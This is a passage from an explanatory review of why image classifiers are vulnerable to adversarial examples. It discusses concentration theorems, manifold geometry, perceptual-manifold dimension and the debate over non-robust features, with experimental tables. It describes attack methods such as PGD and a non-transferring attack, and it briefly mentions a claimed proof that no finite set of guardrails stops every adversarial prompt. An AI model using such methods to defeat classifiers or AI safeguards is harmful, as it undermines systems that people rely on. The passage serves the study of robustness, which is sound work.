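- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The slope therefore stays above 2C/3 for the whole distance of 2a/C, and the output falls by at least 4a/3. This is more than a, so the sign flips. No attack could do much better in general, because flipping the sign of even a single linear unit with random weights typically takes a change of about 1/√N of the input's length.

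This proof assumes a fixed depth, layers that do not widen much, and smooth activation functions, so it does not cover the ordinary ReLU. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem and Daniely's ReLU theorem also require the number of channels (values at each position) to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the input's size, but a colour photograph has only three channels.

The theorems show that small input changes can flip the output of a network with random weights, so the weakness can exist before training. They do not show that it must remain afterward. Gilmer and colleagues' squaring network started with random weights and had no adversarial examples after training. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' convolutional networks, the effect of image size persisted after adversarial training but weakened as that training got stronger. Daniely points to separate proofs for trained networks, but they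 cover only two-layer networks.

### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

A random point in the cube of pixel values looks like television static. The cube theorem guarantees nothing at an l2 change of 1.74 unless a class such as cats fills at least one two-billionth of the cube. If cats filled that much, a few billion random draws would probably include one. Photographs are clearly much rarer than that, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar.

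If photographs lie on a thin surface within the cube, their density is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to each pixel thickens the surface and makes the density finite, so the theorem can be applied to the noisy images. But noisy cat images still fill far too little of the cube for the theorem to guarantee adversarial examples.

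Their experiments also suggest that dimension is not the main cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels and proved that the best achievable robustness grows in proportion to the image's width. Doubling the width doubles both the image's l2 length and the change needed to fool every possible classifier. Ordinary training produced more fragile networks on the larger digits, but with adversarial training, robustness grew as predicted.

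Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56 × 56 pixel images of digits (3,136 values each) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values each). Both tasks have ten classes, yet the CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which would lower their peak density. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can compute the peak density of real photographs. The paper concludes that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an "ill-posed" question, because the limit depends on the data, the norm and the attacker's strength.

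Human vision seems to be a counterexample. Researchers choose budgets such as 8/255 so that the true label should stay the same, and people do still recognize the altered images. If a theorem proved that every classifier has adversarial examples for these images and budgets, it would apply to people too. Fawzi and colleagues accept this, and say that if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with many random inputs. Nobody can compute the gradients of a person's visual system, so nobody has tested human robustness with a white-box attack. Still, it is hard to believe that almost every photograph has a nearly invisible change that would make a person see a different animal.

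Researchers can also test real datasets for concentration directly. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) uses the term intrinsic robustness for the highest robustness any imperfect classifier could achieve on a given dataset. Researchers estimate it by looking for the set of errors with a given total probability that is close to as few other images as possible. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) did this for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in most settings found a large gap between the estimated limit and what the best robust networks of the time achieved.

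Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed a set that contained 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest mistake was only 1.3. Concentration therefore does not explain why these networks are so fragile. But training may not be able to find a classifier whose errors form such a set, so the gap does not prove that better robustness is achievable.

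A newer impossibility claim is based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem rather than geometry. In 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt to an AI system. The underlying theorem, from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), is that any checker will fail to verify some true statements about the length of the programs that output blocked prompts. Concluding from this that some harmful prompt will always get through requires a further, informal step.

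## Do adversarial examples lie outside the set of natural images?

Most adversarial examples lie outside the set of natural images. The change that fools a network usually points away from natural images in general, rather than towards images of another class. But almost any change to a photograph does the same, including random noise, which does little harm. Lying outside the set therefore doesn't by itself explain why networks are so sensitive to adversarial changes. The best explanation so far is that ordinary training does little to control how a network responds to inputs unlike its training data.

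### Directions that training leaves alone

Later researchers agreed with Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are very improbable inputs, but thought these examples lie in large regions beside the data manifold rather than in tiny pockets. The data manifold is the set of natural inputs, which these researchers think of as a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, measured how few directions CIFAR-10 images mostly vary in. Of the 3,072 possible directions, 98 account for 90% of the variance and 216 for 95%. They then proved what happens in a simple network when the data do not vary at all in some directions. The network has m hidden units and the output

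$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x)$$

where the sign of the output gives the label. Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, which start at random values, and leaves each uᵢ fixed. The inputs have d values each, but they all lie in a flat subspace with ℓ fewer dimensions.

Each training step changes wᵢ by a weighted sum of training inputs. That sum lies in the subspace, so the part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value however long training lasts. These leftover weights have no effect on the training data, but they make the output sensitive to perpendicular changes. If k hidden units are active at an input, the perpendicular part of the gradient very probably has a length of at least

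$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

To find a direction that flips the label, an attacker can add up the leftover weights of all units with a negative uᵢ and subtract those of all units with a positive uᵢ. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a step in this direction raises the input to every unit with a negative uᵢ and lowers the input to every unit with a positive uᵢ. This lowers the output, and a step in the opposite direction raises it. The same direction works for every input in the subspace, and only the sign and length of the step depend on the input.

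The theorem describes a mechanism, but its guarantee is weak for networks of realistic size. It requires many more perpendicular directions than hidden units. Even if CIFAR-10 images varied in only 216 directions, it would cover networks with at most eight hidden units. If the output is 1 and a quarter of the units are active and have the opposite sign, the theorem allows the change to be as long as 47, compared with a length of 55 for an input whose 3,072 values are each about 1.

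Melamed and colleagues also showed that starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones can make the network more robust, because both shrink the leftover part. Tanay and Griffin similarly found that penalizing large weights limits how far a linear boundary tilts.

### Too much space for the training data to cover

A network that resists every change of length ε must give the right answer everywhere within ε of the manifold. That region is a tube with as many dimensions as the whole input space. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, calculated how much of the tube lies within ε of some training example, since adversarial training teaches the network about only this part. For a two-dimensional surface of area A in a d-dimensional space, n training examples cover at most a share

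$$\frac{2\pi n\varepsilon^2}{dA}$$

of the tube. For a surface of k dimensions, the share shrinks roughly as (d − k) to the power −k/2.

They tested this on two parallel squares, one per class, with sides of 20 and a gap of 2. They placed 450 training points so that every point on the squares was within 1 of a training point. In a space of 502 dimensions, balls of radius 1 around the training points cover at most 0.7% of the tube, even though they cover the squares completely. Networks trained adversarially against changes of length up to 1 still made mistakes after shorter changes, and the changes needed got smaller as the researchers added dimensions. Using 1,682 and then 6,498 training points helped, mainly when there were few extra dimensions.

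However, a classifier can still be correct in regions that the training data doesn't cover. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, made no mistakes on this task with the original 450 points. If an attacker changes a coordinate that is zero for all the training data, the input's squared distance from every training point changes by the same amount, so the nearest point stays the same. Extra dimensions therefore cause errors only in classifiers that extrapolate badly into them, as neural networks seem to.

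On MNIST, images altered to fool an adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to 0%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier kept an accuracy of 78% on the same images. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier did fool it, but the altered digits began to look like the digits it mistook them for.

### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes an explanation for how the decision boundary ends up so close to the data. In a simplified picture, all natural images lie on a flat horizontal sheet in the middle of a box, with pictures of cats in some places and pictures of guacamole in others. In the paper's simulations, the boundary lies almost flat along the sheet, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamole, rather than separating them with vertical walls as one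 might expect.

In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. In the clinging phase, the decision boundary moves close to the sheet within a few passes through the data. In the slower dimpling phase, it develops shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough because the network's score changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet, so the boundary does not have to turn sharply between neighbouring examples.

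On this account, an adversarial change moves an image a short way up or down through the boundary. A small change is enough because the score changes quickly in that direction, and the change looks nothing like guacamole because it is perpendicular to the direction of the guacamole pictures. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper, which forces the boundary to turn more sharply and can lower clean accuracy. Shamir and colleagues leave transfer an open problem, though they hope the shared shape of the manifold will help explain it.

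Their two- and three-dimensional simulations show both phases. For a 50-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary. That distance fell quickly at first and then fluctuated, as the account predicts, although it was already small before training.

To test the idea on real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. They ran PGD attacks that could move only along the approximate manifold, attacks that could move only perpendicular to it, and unrestricted attacks. They also compared the total length of an unrestricted adversarial change with the length of its part along the manifold.

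| Images | Total length ÷ length along the manifold | Same ratio for a random change | Length needed along the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | Length needed off the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7 | 364% | 103% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 623% | 101% |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.48 | 570% | 102% |

An attacker confined to the manifold needs a change about four to six times as long as an unrestricted attacker does, while one who must leave the manifold needs a change that is barely longer. But the ratios in the second and third columns show that adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 images are only slightly more perpendicular to the manifold than random changes are, and on the other two datasets they are less perpendicular than random changes. This suggests that adversarial changes leave the manifold mainly because almost any change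 does.

The attack lengths mostly follow from these ratios. If the score is roughly linear near the image and 1/R of the gradient's length lies along the manifold, an attacker confined to the manifold needs a change R times as long. This predicts 368%, 559% and 550%, close to the measured values. So the results are about what we would expect if the gradient were not strongly biased towards either kind of direction. That fits the random leftover weights in Melamed and colleagues' proof, but it does not confirm the dimpled account, in which networks learn to favour off-manifold directions.

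The approximate manifold is also crude. The autoencoder's reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images were an average distance of 7.88 from the originals, about 26 times the length of the adversarial changes.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured the angle between adversarial changes and the data in an experiment with two concentric circles, one per class. In a 501-dimensional space, 93% of adversarial changes were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, but more than 99.9% of random changes would be too. In two dimensions, 88% of adversarial changes were that close to perpendicular, compared with 11% of random changes. But in two dimensions the perpendicular direction also leads to the other class, so any sensible classifier's gradient would point that way.

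### Mistakes on the manifold

Networks also make mistakes on the manifold. Gilmer and colleagues found such mistakes on their spheres, which have only one dimension fewer than the space around them. Off-manifold directions alone cannot explain these mistakes.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, compared the two types of mistake on a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. For each adversarial example from an ordinary attack, they searched for the closest image that these operations could produce from the same letter and font. The closest image was almost always the original, so the attack had left the manifold almost at a right angle. Here too, random changes would leave the manifold at nearly a right angle, because the operations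 have only six adjustable numbers and each image has 784 pixels.

In their more informative experiment, the attacker stayed on the manifold by adjusting only the numbers that generate an image, such as its rotation, within a fixed limit. Nobody knows the exact manifolds of handwritten characters or pictures of clothes, so for these they trained a separate image generator on each class and attacked the generator's inputs. These attacks produced changes that made visual sense, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, while ordinary attacks on the same images produced patterns that looked like noise.

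Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As test error fell, attacks along the manifold succeeded less often. The relationship was clearest for the letters and handwritten characters and weaker for clothes, where the generators were less accurate. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, except on networks trained adversarially. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors that an attacker has deliberately searched for, so more data of the same kind removes many of them. More natural images do little to prevent off-manifold examples, because natural images contain almost no information about the directions in which those examples lie. Some defences try to avoid off-manifold examples by moving each input back to the manifold before classifying it.

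### How many dimensions does a network's idea of a cat have?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at everything that a network would confidently call a cat, including images no one would ever photograph. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9:

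$$\mathrm{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

Here D is the number of values in an image. They hypothesize that this set has so many dimensions that every image lies close to it, whatever the image shows. This resembles arguments from concentration of measure, except that training could shrink the set.

To sample the set, they start from an image of pure random noise. They repeatedly change it in the direction that most increases the log-probability of the class, returning any pixel value that goes out of range to the nearest legal value. They stop when the probability passes 0.9. Having collected up to a million samples, they measure how the samples vary. The directions of variation have variances λ₁ to λ_D, and the participation ratio is

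$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in any other, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is only 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction.

They also estimate dimension a second way, using the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. In 10 dimensions, the second neighbour is at least 10% further away than the first for about 39% of samples. In 100 dimensions, this is true of fewer than one sample in 10,000. The method underestimates high dimensions unless it has an enormous number of samples, so the researchers treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

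They applied the same methods to CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. CLIP gives a similarity score instead of class probabilities, so they sampled images whose similarity to a caption was at least 0.6.

| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio of its class sets | Participation ratio of natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
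| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension for CIFAR-10 were about 20 for natural images, at least 500 for the standard network and about 150 for the most robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. They mean that the network classifies exponentially many images as cats that a person would not.

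They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. More robust networks had lower-dimensional class sets, although nobody had trained them for this. Random noise images were also further from the low-dimensional sets than from the high-dimensional ones. Both trends held for ImageNet networks, with the threshold lowered to 0.8. Most samples looked like static, but some from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer.

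A simplified model links dimension to distance. Suppose that the class set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose centre is a random point in the cube of images. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R_{\mathrm{eff}}\right)^2$$

where R_eff is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6. The second term is the gap that remains within the ellipsoid's own dimensions, and it disappears if the ellipsoid is large enough.

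For images of 3,072 values, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but an attacker who can change each value by at most 8/255 can move an image a distance of at most 1.74. In this example, even a full-dimensional ellipsoid is typically much too far away for the attacker to reach.

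### Does high dimension cause the weakness?

Changing the dimension alone changes the distance only in the simplified model. The comparison of real networks shows a correlation, and adversarial training could both lower the dimension of a network's class sets and make the network robust without the lower dimension causing the robustness.

The sampling method may also produce much of the pattern. If a standard network confidently classifies noise as a cat after only a slight change, the samples are still almost pure noise, so they vary in nearly every direction. By the participation-ratio formula, a million images of pure noise would score about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 131,000 at ImageNet's. The standard networks scored about 3,060 and over 130,000. A short distance from noise to the class set therefore tends to produce a high participation ratio, so the correlation between the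 two does not independently confirm the theory.

The set of images that CLIP matched to a caption of random letters had about the same dimension as the sets it matched to real captions. Salvatore and colleagues take this as further evidence of misalignment, but it could equally mean that the measurement depends mostly on the starting noise. The CLIP threshold also excludes most real photographs, which score only about 0.3 against a simple caption.

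The fixed threshold of 0.9 creates a similar problem for robust networks. They typically give the correct class a probability of 60% to 70%, whereas standard networks often give it 95% or more. A typical photograph of a cat therefore falls outside a robust network's "cat" set. Rescaling the logits can enlarge the set without changing any label, so the set's size at a fixed threshold is not enough to measure a network's robustness. A fairer comparison would adjust the threshold to each network's usual confidence.

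An adversarial example also doesn't need to reach 90% confidence. The squared distance from noise to the lowest-dimensional sets was about 600, or a length of about 24, and the distance from natural images was only slightly shorter. These are upper bounds, because the sampling method may not take the shortest route, but they are far above 1.74. Yet a network with one of the highest robust accuracies in the study, 71%, still fails on more than a quarter of test images within the usual budget. In those failures, the image probably crosses a nearby boundary and is misclassified with modest confidence, which the distance to a high-confidence set does not measure.

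The comparison with people is uneven too, because the network's set contains every input it would accept, while the human set contains only photographs from a dataset. People also recognise cats in line drawings, photographic negatives and pictures covered in static. Including such images would probably raise the dimension of the human set, but that set would still exclude the pure static that standard networks accept.

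The two estimates of dimension sometimes differ widely. For the network with 71% robust accuracy, the deer class has a participation ratio of 80 but a nearest-neighbour estimate of 289. For the dog class, the paper gives 133 and 2,138, but 2,138 is probably a misprint, perhaps of 213.8. Together with the values for deer and horse, 289 each, it would raise the average over the ten classes to at least 270, yet the paper reports about 150 for the most robust networks. Two similar values for another network, 2,176 and 2,183, look wrong for the same reason.

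A more direct test is to change a network's geometry and measure the effect on its robustness. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) did this for the hidden layers of small networks in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*. They trained one layer at a time, keeping images from different classes slightly further apart, on average, than images from the same class. On handwritten digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, these networks lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM and random noise than a conventionally trained network did. But FGSM is a weak attack, and the experiment did not change the dimension of the class sets in image space, so the result is weak evidence that lowering that dimension would make a network robust.

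## Are adversarial perturbations real patterns that people do not see?

Many adversarial perturbations are real patterns that people don't notice. The changes that an ordinary attack makes to an image contain patterns that also help networks classify new, unaltered photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed this by training a network on attacked images that all looked mislabelled to a person. The network still learned to classify real photographs, which it could not have done if attacks only exploited directions that training leaves alone, as they do in Melamed and colleagues' proof. But some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns, so this explanation covers only part of the vulnerability.

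### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the animal looks. They consider two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right]\ge\rho$$

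Here 𝔼 is the average over the data. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if the correlation is still at least γ after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

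Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what this means for a linear feature, which measures how far an image lies along one direction. An attack with an l2 budget of ε lowers the correlation by ε/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the data in that direction. If the correlation is 0.6, σ is 0.25 and ε is 0.5, the attack lowers the correlation by 2, to −1.4. A correlation can't start above 1, so every linear feature with σ smaller than ε is non-robust. These features lie along the directions of low variation in which Tanay and Griffin's boundaries tilted.

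Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that improves its predictions, whether or not people can see it. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, proved that on certain structured data, a network mainly learns non-robust features under ordinary training, while adversarial training strengthens the robust ones.

### Filtering a dataset

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can list a photograph's features, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter out the non-robust ones.

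For each CIFAR-10 training image, the researchers recorded the activity in the robust network's last hidden layer. They then picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activity. The adjusted image received the first image's label. Any feature that the robust network ignores should keep its value from the random starting image, and so be unrelated to the label. As a control, they built a "non-robust" dataset in the same way from an ordinary network.

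| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robust dataset | 85.4% | about 48% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Networks trained normally on the robust dataset were much more robust than those trained normally on the original data, though much less robust than adversarially trained networks. Other architectures showed the same pattern, so the images did not simply encode the first network's weights.

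Later tests with AutoAttack support a modest version of this result. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the robust dataset and measured about 19% robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure. Accuracy was about 12% in one test and 3.5% in another against l-infinity changes of 4/255, half the usual budget. They conclude that filtering the data alone does not make a network reliably robust.

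### Training on images that look mislabelled

In the relabelling experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify photographs. They trained an ordinary network and used PGD to change each training image until that network gave it a chosen wrong label. The l2 budget for CIFAR-10 was 0.5, so the images looked almost the same as before. They then relabelled each image with the chosen class, trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled images, and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

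They assigned the incorrect labels in two ways. In the random-label dataset, each image got a random class as its label. In the next-class dataset, each image got the label of the class after its own in the list, so every CIFAR-10 dog was labeled "frog". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine animal classes.

| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
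|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label dataset | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next-class dataset | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet scores are harder to judge because 118 of the dataset's 203 original categories are dogs. If the test images are spread evenly over those categories, always answering "dog" would score 58%.

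The next-class result is more striking. A network that learned from the visible content of the CIFAR-10 images would label dogs as frogs and score close to zero on the ordinary test. The actual network gave the true class for 43.7% of test images and the next class for only 16.2%, so it had learned more from the invisible changes than from the visible content.

The result reversed when Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the next-class images. A new network trained on these images gave the true class for 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%. Changes within the budget rarely fool an adversarially trained network, so the images contained few patterns from the next class, and the new network learned from their visible content instead.

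### Transfer between architectures

If non-robust features are real patterns in the data, networks trained separately on similar data should learn many of the same ones. An attacker who reverses such a feature to fool one network will then often fool another. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial digits, made to fool one network, also fooled a second network that shared no training images with the first.

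Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five architectures on the next-class images made with a 50-layer residual network, then measuring their accuracy on ordinary photographs. When the same architectures were given ordinary training instead, the residual network's adversarial examples most often fooled the ones that had learned most from the next-class images. The same held when they counted only attacks that produced the intended wrong label. This is what the theory predicts, although five architectures are a small sample, and a general similarity to the residual network could raise both measures.

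### Why the most accurate classifier can be fragile

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a problem simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each class is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points. The clouds have their centres at μ and −μ and share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier is

$$C(x)=\mathrm{sign}\left(x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu\right)$$

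When the measurements vary independently, this gives each one a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance.

For example, suppose the first measurement averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weights are 1 and 20. The classifier is correct 98.7% of the time, but a change of length 0.25 is enough to move an average member of either class to the boundary. A classifier that used only the first measurement would require a change of length 1, but would be correct only 84% of the time.

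The classifier is fragile because it in effect measures distance in standard deviations, while the limit on the attacker is set in ordinary length. The second measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1, so changing it by 0.2 moves the point by two standard deviations but uses little of the length allowed. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a given total variance, the attacker can do the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction.

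They also proved, for a slightly simplified version of the problem, that adversarial training learns the correct μ but replaces Σ with

$$\Sigma_r=\frac{1}{2}\Sigma+\frac{1}{\lambda}I+\sqrt{\frac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma+\frac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget. The classifier now treats the data as more spread out than they are, especially in narrow directions. In the example, 1/λ = 0.1 corresponds to a typical attack of length 0.29. The variances rise from 1 and 0.01 to about 1.19 and 0.14, and the weights become 0.84 and 1.46. An average member of a class is now 0.67 from the boundary instead of 0.25, but accuracy falls to 90.8%.

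The angle between the weights and the line joining the class centres also falls, from 76 to 49 degrees. This may help explain why the gradients of robust networks are easier to interpret. Tanay and Griffin had seen a similar tilt in classifiers that fitted noise, where it did not improve accuracy. In the Gaussian example, however, removing the tilt makes the classifier less accurate, as Tsipras and colleagues had found in a related model.

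### Adversarial examples without useful patterns

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims and published their comments with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, each reproduced the relabelling experiment with their own code. The debate has therefore been about what the result means.

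In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others. His attack pushes the target network towards the wrong class while keeping the predictions of ten similar networks correct. He then repeated the next-class experiment on CIFAR-10 with ordinary PGD and with his own attack, using an l2 budget of 2.5, five times that of the original experiment.

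| Attack | Fools the target network | Also fools a newly trained network | After relabelling: gives the true class | After relabelling: gives the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, l2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's images learned almost nothing from the invisible perturbations, so those perturbations exploit quirks of a single network. Random leftover weights like those in Melamed and colleagues' proof could produce such quirks, because these weights differ between networks. The table also shows that the original effect varies in strength. With l-infinity PGD, the new network learned more from the visible content than from the perturbations.

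In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that their original paper claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the quirks of individual networks will not remove the vulnerability. They added that Nakkiran's examples support their account of transfer, because the perturbations from which networks learn nothing also fail to transfer.

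Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data have no non-robust features. His images were entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. Nakkiran trained an 18-layer residual network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on almost all test images. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, before it began to fit the wrong labels.

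Overfitting of this kind can't be the whole explanation either. *Feature Purification* (2020) proves that in one class of problems, a network trained on unlimited data still has almost no robust accuracy.

### Information from the network that made the images

A perturbation might also add a faint trace of something people would recognise, such as a little blue sky for the class "aeroplane". With random labels, the visible content is unrelated to the label, so the new network could learn something from even a faint trace. Goh tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) by training a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. Trained on the random-label dataset, it classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so robust features explain at least part of the 63.3% in the original experiment. Trained on the next-class dataset, it scored 6.8%, worse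 than guessing. Faint visible traces therefore don't seem to explain the next-class result, though a more complex classifier might have found some that the linear one missed.

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues that perturbations contain features people can identify, and that these features explain the relabelling result. If so, people miss the patterns because they are faint or buried in noise, not because they are meaningless to people.

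Eric Wallace raised a different concern, that the new network might be copying the old one. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), he trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong. He left the images unaltered but gave them the network's wrong labels. A new network trained only on these mistakes scored 49.7% on ordinary test images. In another experiment, he had a digit classifier label pictures of clothes as digits. A new network trained on those pictures and labels classified 91% of real handwritten digits correctly, though it had seen none in training.

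A network's wrong answers clearly contain a lot of information about what it has learned, and a new network can learn from them without perturbations. But the source network also agreed with the labels on Nakkiran's images, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing useful, so this agreement is not enough. Engstrom and colleagues argue that Wallace's new networks were copying useful features, which is consistent with their own account. For example, if the first network labels a horse on grass as a frog because of the green background, the second can learn from this mistake that green backgrounds often go with frogs.

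On any of these readings, the next-class result shows that a new network can learn about the real classes from the small changes made by an ordinary attack, even when the visible content points to the wrong classes. It does not show that the useful information is a separate pattern in photographs. Goh pointed out that combining a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one produces a feature that meets the formal definition of useful and non-robust. An attacker could reverse the combined feature by changing only its useless part.

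The original team replied that their experiment rules this out, because a new network would link the useful part to the wrong class and fail on ordinary images. That reply assumes the new network learns the two parts separately. If it tends to learn the mixture as a single unit, it could link that unit to the new label during training, and the useful part would then help it on ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a related mechanism, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other.

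### Networks that learn without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues question whether non-robust features are useful more broadly. They trained networks on filtered datasets like those in the first experiment, using ordinary training with labels and three methods that learn without labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's learned features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images. For CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.79 with the robust dataset but 0.31 with the non-robust one.

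Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same, but they transferred well between three different architectures that had all learned from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

The transfer result limits the original account, since it suggests that networks share these features partly because they share a training method. The low ratio is weaker evidence. Each image in the non-robust dataset looks mostly like its random starting image, and a method trained without labels is unlikely to pick out the faint pattern that predicts the label over the obvious content. Even if the method fails to learn that pattern, the pattern may still predict the label, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues require of a "useful" feature. Li, Wang and colleagues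 also did not repeat the relabelling experiment, so their results do not explain how a network can learn to recognise animals from pictures that all seem to have the wrong label.

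## Does training lead networks to fragile internal representations?

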